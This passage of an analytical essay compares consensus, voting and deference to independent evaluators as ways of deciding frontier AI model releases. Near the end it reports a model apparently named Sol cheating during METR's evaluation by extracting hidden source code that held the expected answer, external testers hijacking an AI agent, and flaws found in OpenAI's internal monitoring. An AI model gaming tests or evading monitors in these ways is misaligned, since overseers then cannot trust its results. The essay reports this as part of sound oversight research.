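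Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act itself. Meta still had to obey the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that companies outside the code have to prove their compliance in other ways, which may take more time and effort. Because companies also had this legal reason to sign, the high rate of signing is weak evidence that people comply with what they have helped to write.

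The code leaves the decision to release a particular model to the signatory, which may put the model on the market only if it has itself found the systemic risks acceptable.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, also wrote rules without deciding whether to release any particular model. In April 2023 it brought together dozens of experts to draft shared rules for releasing large models. It admitted in *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* that there was no consensus on which risks mattered most. Six months later, when Partnership on AI (2023) published the draft guidance for public comment, its head of AI safety described it as "consensus-based".

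*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* gives developers up to 22 recommendations, depending on how capable their model is and how they plan to release it. For frontier models, it favours staged releases and restricted access until the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. People from more than 40 institutions contributed. Of the fifteen working group members listed, eight worked for technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. But the page warns readers not to take the guidance as representing the views of the individual contributors or their organisations. So although the experts may well have reached a consensus on the text, their employers had not agreed to follow it.

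JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the third set of rules. These are technical standards that companies can use to show that their high-risk AI systems comply with the AI Act. The committee sets requirements for whole categories of product and does not approve individual releases.

BigScience came closest to deciding a release by consensus. More than 1,000 researchers took part in this open project, coordinated by the company Hugging Face. In July 2022 they published the weights of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Participants had discussed their values and written an ethical charter, and some drafted a licence that lets anyone download the model but forbids specific harmful uses. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), presents the licence as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use.

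The compromise changed the terms of a real release, which neither the EU code nor the Partnership on AI guidance did directly. However, the people who reached it were building the model themselves and had joined a project committed to openness. They did not have to persuade a company with billions of dollars at stake, and the wider public had no separate power to object. The compromise also depended on downloaders obeying the licence, since anyone who ignores the forbidden uses has the same weights as everyone else.

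### Whether discussion produces agreement on AI risk

Consensus would be much easier to reach if people who disagree about AI risk came closer to agreeing after hearing each other's arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

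For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for the sources of their disagreement. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Over the eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

The medians moved towards each other, but the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times as high. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the gap, because the participants had plenty of time to clear it up. They also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning whether this had happened would be expected to close only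 about 5% of the gap.

The two groups agreed more when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, including a severe fall in human well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about how quickly things would happen and which outcomes the question covered.

More recent data gives little reason to expect events to settle the matter soon. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term predictions from a larger tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but participants with more accurate short-term predictions were not noticeably more or less worried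 about extinction.

A release committee faces narrower questions than the participants in the 2023 experiment did. Its members may disagree strongly about the year 2100 and still agree on whether a known attack gets past a classifier, because they can test it. The experiment also had few participants, and since they did not have to make a joint decision, they had no reason to look for a compromise such as a smaller release. Still, a chair should not expect a few more meetings to settle a disagreement that comes from people's general expectations about AI. Rough consensus is therefore more realistic than full consensus, and the chair will often have to overrule somebody.

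### Delay and vague wording

Consensus takes time. ISO/IEC normally allow 12 weeks for the vote on a new project, at least eight weeks for comments on a draft, 12 weeks for the main national vote and six for the final one. Together these stages take at least 38 weeks if nobody shortens or skips one, not counting drafting time. OpenAI, by comparison, launched Astra four weeks after finding that it might be a Critical model.

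JTC 21 shows how a deadline can weaken a consensus process. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to be published after a successful first national vote, without the usual second one. These measures saved time by removing some of the opportunities to object, which were the reason for seeking consensus.

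Supporters can reply that a release body could agree on the tests and safeguards months in advance, then decide only whether a particular model had met them, rather than write a technical standard from nothing. It could also set a time limit, but it would then need a default for when the parties fail to agree in time, and that default favours one side. A developer that can release after 30 days only has to wait, as do the evaluators if the default is a hold.

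Groups can also reach agreement by choosing words that everyone can interpret in their own way. The Partnership on AI guidance asks developers to give outside evaluators "sufficient" access and time before release. A developer might think two weeks sufficient while an evaluator wants three months, and both could endorse that wording. The guidance also recommends that developers set up internal processes to determine, among other things, when they should not release a model, which leaves the answer to each developer.

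Resnick is especially critical of agreements that people reach by trading objections. An evaluator might drop a complaint about a model's safeguards if the developer stops objecting to the publication of a critical report. Both sides then agree, but the safeguards are no better and any faults in the report remain. A chair can guard against this by asking the evaluator how the safeguard problem was solved. When wording is vague, the chair can ask both sides to apply it to an actual case before they approve it, because if they disagree about whether two weeks would be enough, for example, they have not yet agreed on a rule.

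### Blocking and silence

Under strict unanimity, one stubborn member can block any decision. That member may be right, but may also be protecting a competitor or holding out for a concession, and a veto gives people a reason to vote strategically. Rough consensus avoids this problem by letting the chair overrule an objection that the group has answered. But an evaluator with a sound objection can also be overruled, so the group has to trust the chair to distinguish sound objections from obstruction.

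Some members may also stop objecting because they are tired. Resnick describes a minority that still considers a proposal deeply flawed but no longer has the energy to argue and tells the others to do what they want. He calls this capitulation and says it does not create consensus. A chair has to make sure the group answers a serious objection even if the person who raised it has left. A proposal also needs some active supporters, so complete apathy is not enough for consensus.

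In practice, organisers can easily treat silence as assent. The EU process gave participants two weeks to comment in writing on a long legal and technical text. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to this, while a small patients' group may have one volunteer working in the evenings. If the group sends nothing, the chairs cannot tell whether it is satisfied. Outreach can reduce the problem. According to the European Commission, the chairs of the EU code planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions after the third draft. A release body could also pay users' representatives for their time and require each to state that they have no unresolved objection.

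### Lotteries that everyone can accept

Sometimes every option is unacceptable to somebody. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies whether a group could still agree on a random mixture of the options, called a lottery. For example, a developer might send 90% of its customers' requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one.

 

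In Choo and colleagues' model, each person scores every option from 0 to 1 and has a minimum score that they will accept. A person's score for a lottery is the average of their scores for the options, weighted by each option's probability. In an example with three people and three options, the lottery picks option A 25% of the time, B 60% and C 15%.

| Person | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Minimum | Score for the lottery |
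|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to all three people. Person 3, for instance, rejects B because it scores only 0.2. But all three accept the lottery.

A suitable lottery does not always exist. Suppose there are only two options, and two people each value a different one and see no value in the other. If each wants at least a 60% chance of getting their favourite, the probabilities would have to add up to at least 120%, so no lottery can satisfy both. The group then needs a new option, such as a release with stronger safeguards.

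Choo and colleagues' main results concern a procedure for finding a lottery without asking people for their scores. Each person says only whether they accept a proposed lottery. Anyone who refuses is asked about other mixtures to narrow down the point at which they switch from no to yes, and the next proposal is consistent with their answers. Choo and colleagues prove that this either finds a lottery that everyone accepts or establishes that none exists. With *n* people, *m* options and scores in steps of size ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to *n*² + *nm* log(1/ε). A randomised version can need far fewer questions when there are many people and few options, because a small number of demanding people determine the answer. If no lottery works, a group of at most *m* people is enough to prove it.

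These proofs assume that people answer honestly and consistently, and Choo and colleagues deliberately leave strategic answers aside. A developer or evaluator who overstated the minimum they would accept could raise the chance that the lottery picks their favourite option. The proofs also assume that people judge a lottery by its average outcome. Someone who refuses any appreciable chance of a catastrophe does not, because good results in the other cases would not compensate them for that risk.

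Randomising could also fail as a safeguard. If a developer sends a random 10% of requests to a riskier model, an attacker who submits the same request 20 times has an 88% chance of reaching that model at least once. The developer could assign each customer to one model permanently, but then some customers would get a worse product by chance, and an attacker could open more accounts. With open weights, a lottery could only decide whether to publish them. If the draw favoured publication, the people who had accepted a 10% chance of release would face all of its consequences, and the developer could not take the weights back.

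## The view that the parties should vote

A body that decides by consensus can keep arguing until somebody gives up, and the chair then has to judge whether the others answered that person's objection. With a vote, the chair doesn't have to make that judgement. The members hear the evidence by an agreed date, each votes yes or no, and the body has a decision the same day.

A vote also leaves a clear record of dissent. If six members approve a release and three oppose it, the minutes can show who objected and what they expected to go wrong. If the safeguards later fail in the way they predicted, nobody can claim that the danger was unforeseeable. Consensus tends to obscure dissent, because it is hard to tell afterwards which members wanted the decision and which reluctantly accepted it.

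Majority voting also gives no single party a veto, so an evaluator with ties to a rival company cannot block a release alone. The developer's three staff need votes from other parties to approve one.

A majority can win a vote without answering the minority, which is the main complaint of people who prefer consensus. Most supporters of voting would therefore have the members discuss the evidence before voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), discussion usually improves people's judgements because they share what they know, although it can also lead a group into a mistake.

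### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the best-known argument for trusting a majority. He imagined a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of choosing correctly, which is above one half, and one member being right doesn't make another more or less likely to be right. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 100%.

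If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time. The theorem also implies that voting makes a body less accurate when its members are usually wrong. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, so the body would do better to let one member, picked at random, decide.

A release decision only partly meets the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, and a disagreement about values may not have one. The parties can partly avoid this problem by first agreeing how much risk to accept and then voting on whether the model stays within that limit.

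The members also have to be right more often than not on the question they are voting on. People who usually judge models well may mostly be wrong about a model that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. A secret ballot also does not make their judgements independent, since nine people who have read the same faulty test report can all make the same mistake.

Having more than two options is less of a problem. Suppose the choice is between a hold, a limited release and a full release, and the option with the most votes wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem in which members need only be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. Members who chose correctly 40% of the time and picked each of the other two options 30% of the time would meet this condition, though only a large group of them would be reliable.

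### How large a majority release should need

How strict the requirement should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a wrongful release does nine times as much harm as a wrongful hold, and let *q* be the probability that the model is safe. If a wrongful hold does 1 unit of harm, releasing the model has an expected harm of 9 × (1 − *q*), and holding it has an expected harm of *q*. Releasing has the lower expected harm when *q* > 9 × (1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above 90%.

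If a wrongful release is *k* times as bad as a wrongful hold, release is justified only when the probability that the model is safe is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). A body might set *k* at 9 for a model on the developer's own servers and at 99 for open weights, which nobody can recall. The required probability would then be 90% for the first and 99% for the second.

The body still has to turn the vote count into a probability that the model is safe. Condorcet gave a formula for this, which the political philosopher Christian List extended in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (2004). The formula starts with the odds that the model is safe before anyone votes. If each member is right with probability *p*, each vote for release multiplies those odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin between the two sides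 matters.

If each member is right 70% of the time, each vote in the margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. A 6 to 3 vote has a margin of three, which turns even odds into odds of about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. A 5 to 4 vote has a margin of one and gives 70%, the same as asking a single member. The table shows the probability that the model is safe after each possible vote for release, starting from even odds.

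| Vote for release | Members right 70% of the time | Members right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 8 to 1 | 99.7% | 94% |
| 7 to 2 | 98.6% | 88% |
| 6 to 3 | 93% | 77% |
| 5 to 4 | 70% | 60% |

To be 90% sure that the model is safe, the more accurate body needs six votes out of nine and the less accurate one needs eight. The number of votes needed also depends on what share of the models under review are safe. If only a quarter are, a 6 to 3 vote by the more accurate body makes it 81% likely that the model is safe, so that body needs seven votes to reach 90%.

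People easily confuse a 90% probability of being right with a 90% supermajority. In a body of nine, a 90% supermajority would require unanimity, but with the more accurate members, a vote of 6 to 3 gives a 93% probability. Among 99 equally accurate members, a vote of 51 to 48 also gives 93%, because the margin is again three. List points out that, by this reasoning, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. Few people would believe that of a real crowd, largely because a thousand people seldom all have independent sources of information.

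Fixed percentages can also fail in large bodies. Suppose release needs 75% of the votes and each member is right 70% of the time. When a model is safe, about 70% of a large body will vote for it, so a larger body is more certain to reject safe models. List accepts other reasons to require a supermajority, such as protecting minorities or showing that a decision has wide support. A two-thirds rule may suit a body that wants most of the people who bear a risk to have agreed to it, but that is an argument about legitimacy that the jury theorem does not support.

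The table assumes that members recognise safe and unsafe models equally well, but List also gives a formula for members who do not. Suppose nine optimists approve 90% of safe models but reject only 55% of unsafe ones. If they vote 6 to 3 for release, the probability that the model is safe is 28%, lower than before they voted. They rarely object to a safe model, so their three objections outweigh the six approvals. The probability passes 90% only if they vote at least 8 to 1 for release. A body made up mostly of a developer's enthusiastic staff might well need to require a majority that large.

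### Giving accurate members more weight

Real members differ in accuracy, and an equal vote can waste the knowledge of the most accurate one. Suppose an evaluator is right 90% of the time and two user representatives are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, mostly because both representatives are sometimes wrong and outvote the evaluator.

Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) gives the best way to weight such votes. If the members judge independently and both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, each member's vote should have a weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that member's accuracy. The side with the greater total weight wins. With natural logarithms, the evaluator's weight is 2.20 and each representative's is 0.41. The two representatives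 together can never outweigh the evaluator, so the best weighted vote is the same as deferring to her. It would take six people of their accuracy, all voting against her, to outweigh her.

The formula can also give less accurate members a deciding vote. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority and 90% for either of the best two alone. The two experts decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they do not. A release body could adopt this as a written rule, with two evaluators deciding together and the remaining members voting only if the evaluators split.

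When approval and rejection are equally likely to be correct, a member who approves every model is right half the time, so that member's vote gets a weight of log(0.5/0.5), which is zero.

The evaluator's power also depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. When one is worse, Shapley and Grofman keep the same weights but require a larger weighted majority. If the body must be 90% sure that a model is safe, the evaluator who is right 90% of the time can still block a release that both representatives want. But if she favours release and they both oppose it, the probability of safety is only 80%, and the body should hold the model. If one representative joins her, the probability is exactly 90%, which is enough for release.

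### Who could measure accuracy

Weighted voting needs an estimate of each member's accuracy, and nobody has reliable estimates for AI safety. Shapley and Grofman suggest using people's track records or, if there are none, having the experts rate one another and combining the ratings over several rounds.

Track records would build up slowly. If a member has judged 14 out of 20 releases correctly, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Even 20 results would be hard to collect, because wrongly holding back a release leaves little evidence. By the time a record is long enough to be useful, the member is also judging different models from the ones in that record.

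The body could collect more data by scoring narrower predictions. Before each release, members could privately estimate whether outside testers will break a given safeguard within 30 days, or how many false alarms the monitoring will raise in its first month. Each release could provide dozens of these questions, and someone outside the developer could keep the scores. But people who answer these questions well may not be good at judging rare disasters, and short-term accuracy did not settle the disagreement about extinction in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

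Ratings by other members would be quicker, but the developer's staff would be rating people who can delay their product, and evaluators would be rating firms that compete with them for work.

The philosopher David Estlund argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some people may well be better judges than others, but nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by them. A users' representative whose vote counts for a fifth of an evaluator's could make the same objection, especially if the only evidence of the evaluator's better judgment is a doctorate.

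A poor estimate of members' accuracy may do little damage, though. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to let the third decide alone. If the first member's accuracy is really 65%, simple majority becomes the best rule. Choosing the wrong rule lowers the group's accuracy by less than three percentage points in either case. A body without good data could therefore start with equal votes and change the weights only when the differences between members become large and obvious. Accuracy has no meaning for questions of value, so there the body would have to keep equal votes or find some other basis for the weights.

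### When each condition passes and the release fails

Suppose a body will release a model only if its safety tests were sound and its safeguards are adequate. Three members judge both conditions.

| | Were the tests sound? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

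Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the release that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed the general problem in 2002.

If the body votes on the conditions and lets the results decide the release, the model is released even though two of the three members think it should not be. If the body votes directly on the release, it holds the model back but cannot tell the developer what to fix, because a majority thinks the tests were fine and a majority thinks the safeguards are too.

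The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the more accurate voting method depends on what the members are good at. Voting separately on each condition for release makes sense if members can judge tests and safeguards well but have trouble combining those judgments. Voting directly on release makes sense if their overall impression is more reliable than their reasons.

The two methods also differ in how often they lead to each kind of mistake. Suppose each of the three members judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, independently. If a model meets both conditions, the body releases it 61% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 49% of the time when it votes on the release. If the model fails one condition, the body wrongly releases it 17% of the time when it votes on the conditions and 11% of the time when it votes on the release. A body that considers wrongly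 releasing a model much worse than wrongly holding one back therefore has a reason to vote on the release itself.

The problem gets worse with more conditions. If there is a third condition, such as the developer being able to withdraw the model quickly, each member might reject a different one. All three conditions would then pass 2 to 1, and the body would release a model that every member opposes. A body that prefers to vote on conditions, perhaps to give the developer clear reasons, could prevent this by also holding a final vote on the release.

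The group should choose its method for deciding before anyone knows how the members lean. Otherwise, a chair who has heard the three members talk can get either result by choosing what they vote on.

### Voting on the standard before the model exists

The parties could also vote much earlier. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, to each stage of building an AI system. They want the people affected by a system to decide, at the start of development, which measurements and thresholds would justify deploying it. A second collective decision may be needed once the system is finished, because people can disagree about whether it has met a threshold.

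Supporters of voting suggest taking the median for numerical thresholds. Suppose nine members, three from each group, are asked how likely it must be that a model is safe before it is released. The developer's staff answer 60%, 70% and 75%, the users' representatives 85%, 90% and 95%, and the evaluators 95%, 99% and 99.9%. The median is 90%, and it would stay there if one evaluator's answer rose from 99% to 100% or one developer's fell from 60% to zero. Either change would move an average, so both members would have a reason to exaggerate.

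Choosing the measurements is a different problem, because a majority could choose all of them. Suppose the body can choose three tests. The six members from the developer and the users all want tests of usefulness, speed and needless refusals, and the three evaluators want tests of hacking, deception and resistance to jailbreaks. If the three most popular tests win, the evaluators get none of theirs. Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods designed for electing committees, some of which represent groups in proportion to their size. Under a proportional method, the evaluators, who are a third of the members, would get one of the three tests.

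Fixing the standard a year earlier would make the final vote narrower and harder to manipulate, since members could not easily raise or lower it for a particular model. But a standard that old may miss an ability nobody expected the model to have. Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework but have not tried it on a real system. In their formal model, the developer does not vote, because the developer ultimately decides how the system works.

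### Seats, quorums and ballots

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe the practical choices a company faces when it sets up a committee to oversee its ethics. Such a committee could also review releases. They warn that rules which seem like formalities can greatly affect what a board does.

One such rule determines whether a vote needs a majority of all members or only of those present. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, counts those present. If a body of nine did the same with a quorum of five, three votes could be enough to release a model, and the developer has three. A high quorum causes a different problem. If it were seven, the three evaluators could stay away to prevent a vote they would otherwise lose 6 to 3. One of Bachmann and colleagues' tests of a fair procedure is that nobody should be worse off for taking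 part, and this quorum fails it. Requiring five yes votes, however many members attend, would solve both problems.

The body could also require support from each group. In the original case, where the developer and the users favour release and the evaluators oppose it, this rule would block release.

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Five votes out of nine | Release |
| A majority in at least two of the three groups | Release |
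| Five votes, including at least one from each group | Hold, but one evaluator could change it |
| A majority in every group | Hold, until two evaluators agree |

The last rule gives each group a veto, which brings back much of what supporters of voting wanted to avoid. Anthropic has a two-group version of this rule, since its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve certain decisions. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) go further in *The Last Vote*, proposing seven categories of participant, including affected communities and international partners, with veto rights for stakeholder groups over high-risk uses. If seven groups each had a veto and each independently approved 90% of safe systems, only 48% would get through. Requiring at least one vote from each group seems a better compromise, because the majority has to persuade someone on the other side, but not everyone.

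Nine members cannot tie if they all vote, but some may have to abstain. Schuett and colleagues write that board members must abstain when they have a conflict of interest. Read strictly, that rule would exclude the developer's employees from almost every release decision, and the 6 to 3 vote would become 3 to 3. The chair could have a casting vote, but that would give a large advantage to whoever appoints the chair. If wrongly releasing a system is much worse than wrongly holding it back, a tie should mean a hold, because an even split among equally accurate members does not change the probability that the system is safe.

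Members should submit their votes at the same time, so that nobody can wait to see how a respected colleague votes. Whether the votes should also stay secret is harder to settle, because secrecy protects an evaluator who hopes the developer will hire her firm again, but users cannot hold their representatives to account without knowing how they voted. The body could publish the count and the written reasons immediately, and each member's vote after a year or two.

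Even members who want the right answer may have a reason to vote against their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who realises that her vote matters only if the others are split 4 to 4. She believes the defendant is guilty, but in that case four competent colleagues believe the opposite, so she becomes less sure and votes to acquit. On a release body that requires unanimity, an evaluator might reason that her objection matters only if the other eight all approve, and that eight people are unlikely to be wrong. If several evaluators think this way, each withholds a warning the others needed. Sharing the test results before the vote reduces the problem, because members then have less to infer from one another's votes.

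The body also needs to control its own membership and timetable. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee choose the first members, that the board choose their successors, and that nobody be able to remove a member over a decision. If only the company can call a meeting, the body cannot respond to an emergency. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person but only two days' notice of a remote one. A body that might have to withdraw a model would need to meet at similarly short notice.

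### The objection that the seats decide the result

If the members of each group vote the same way, whoever allocates the seats decides the result before anyone has examined the model, and the vote only makes that decision look fair. If the developer and the users favor release and the evaluators oppose it, three seats for each group means the release passes 6 to 3. With five seats for the evaluators and two for each of the others, it fails 5 to 4.

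The users' seats are the hardest to fill. A developer can name its staff and evaluators have employers, but hundreds of millions of users have no organisation to represent them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit they have no clear method for finding legitimate representatives of affected communities. A developer could fill these seats with satisfied customers and effectively control six of the nine votes. Choosing the wrong people can also destroy a board. Google shut down its external AI advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its eight members.

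Supporters of voting can reply that the other methods share this problem. Somebody has to choose the chair of a consensus process, and OpenAI's leadership chooses the advisers who review its releases. A written seat allocation at least lets outsiders see who has how much power and argue about it. The objection also assumes that people always vote with their group, which is less likely on questions of fact. An evaluator who opposed a release because of a particular attack may well change her vote when the developer shows that the attack no longer works. The objection is much stronger on questions of value, since members may be there to defend their group's interests.

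The parties could also agree on how to divide the seats before they know which model they will judge. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board could have contracts with several companies. On such a board, a developer that demanded more seats for developers would also make it easier for its rivals to release risky models. Bachmann and colleagues propose deciding each group's weight democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That takes the choice away from the developer, but somebody still has to decide who sits on the council.

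Finally, the body could agree on several reasonable seat allocations in advance and count each vote under all of them. The release of a model that wins a majority under every allocation does not depend on which one the body uses. If the result changes between allocations, as it does when the evaluators vote against everyone else, the body could require another round of tests or a smaller release before it votes again.

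## The view that independent evaluators should be deferred to

How seats are divided matters much less when the dispute is about something a competent tester can find out. If a developer and its critics disagree about whether a safeguard works, they could act on the findings of someone who has tested it and has no financial interest in the result, instead of voting.

### The case for trusting the testers

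Evaluators who work with several developers see many kinds of failure, and they lose no sales if a launch is delayed. They also find faults that developers have missed. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

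A year later METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

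Deference is easy to justify when the developer can check the evaluator's finding. An evaluator who has broken a safeguard, for example, can show how she did it. If she finds no way to break it, the safeguard may be sound, or she may have had too little time, the wrong version of the model, or less skill than a future attacker. How far anyone should rely on a failure to break the safeguard therefore depends on the conditions of the test.

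### Deferring on the facts but not on the risk

A body that defers to an evaluator on the facts must still decide how much risk is acceptable. If she concludes that a model is 93% likely to be safe, two bodies can accept everything she told them about the model and still reach different decisions. One that requires 90% should release it, while one that requires 99%, perhaps because the developer wants to publish the weights, should hold it back.

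Some people would let the evaluator make the whole decision, because a developer that sets the limit on acceptable risk can raise that limit when it dislikes a result. But an evaluator with that power might hold back too many models out of fear for her reputation.

The parties could instead agree on a risk limit in advance, as they could before a vote, and let the evaluator decide whether the model meets it. She could then block a release without choosing how much risk was acceptable, unless the agreed limit was so vague that she had to set it herself.

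### How outside testing enters a release decision

Evaluators mostly take part by invitation. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. For its o3 model, it gave outside assessors early versions as well as the final candidates for launch.

Independent evaluation is harder for researchers whom companies have not invited. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reviewed seven major AI companies and found their policies on independent evaluation inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers either waited for approval from unresponsive access programmes or risked losing their accounts for breaking company rules. Open-weight models are easier to test independently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists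 a past evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models for which METR needed no help from the companies.

As an invited evaluator of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version (METR, 2026). It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. This was considerably more than METR's predecessor had for GPT-4 in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that team warned that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and fine-tuning it. METR did not state how long it had to test Sol.

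METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

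| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own numbers and used the developer's definition of Critical.

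METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood informally that they would check for confidential material but not alter its conclusions, and it changed none of them after the review. However, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

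METR's finding was favourable, so this case cannot show whether OpenAI would have stopped the launch after an unfavourable one. OpenAI's framework would not have required the company to do so.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-5.5 without confirmation from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the model's safeguards worked. OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with the safeguards, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. AISI did not find the final safeguards inadequate. OpenAI relied on its own external testing campaigns, which it said had confirmed that the configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

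### Evaluators inside the company

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it could probably detect worse misbehaviour. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour better. METR wrote that evaluators cannot distinguish these two cases with a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

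Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for another organisation, are meant to provide that kind of scrutiny. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei made them the first step of his plan to slow the pace of AI progress, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. He promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

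Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, although Clubic notes that the company will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR must keep the team's work separate from its other projects with Anthropic.

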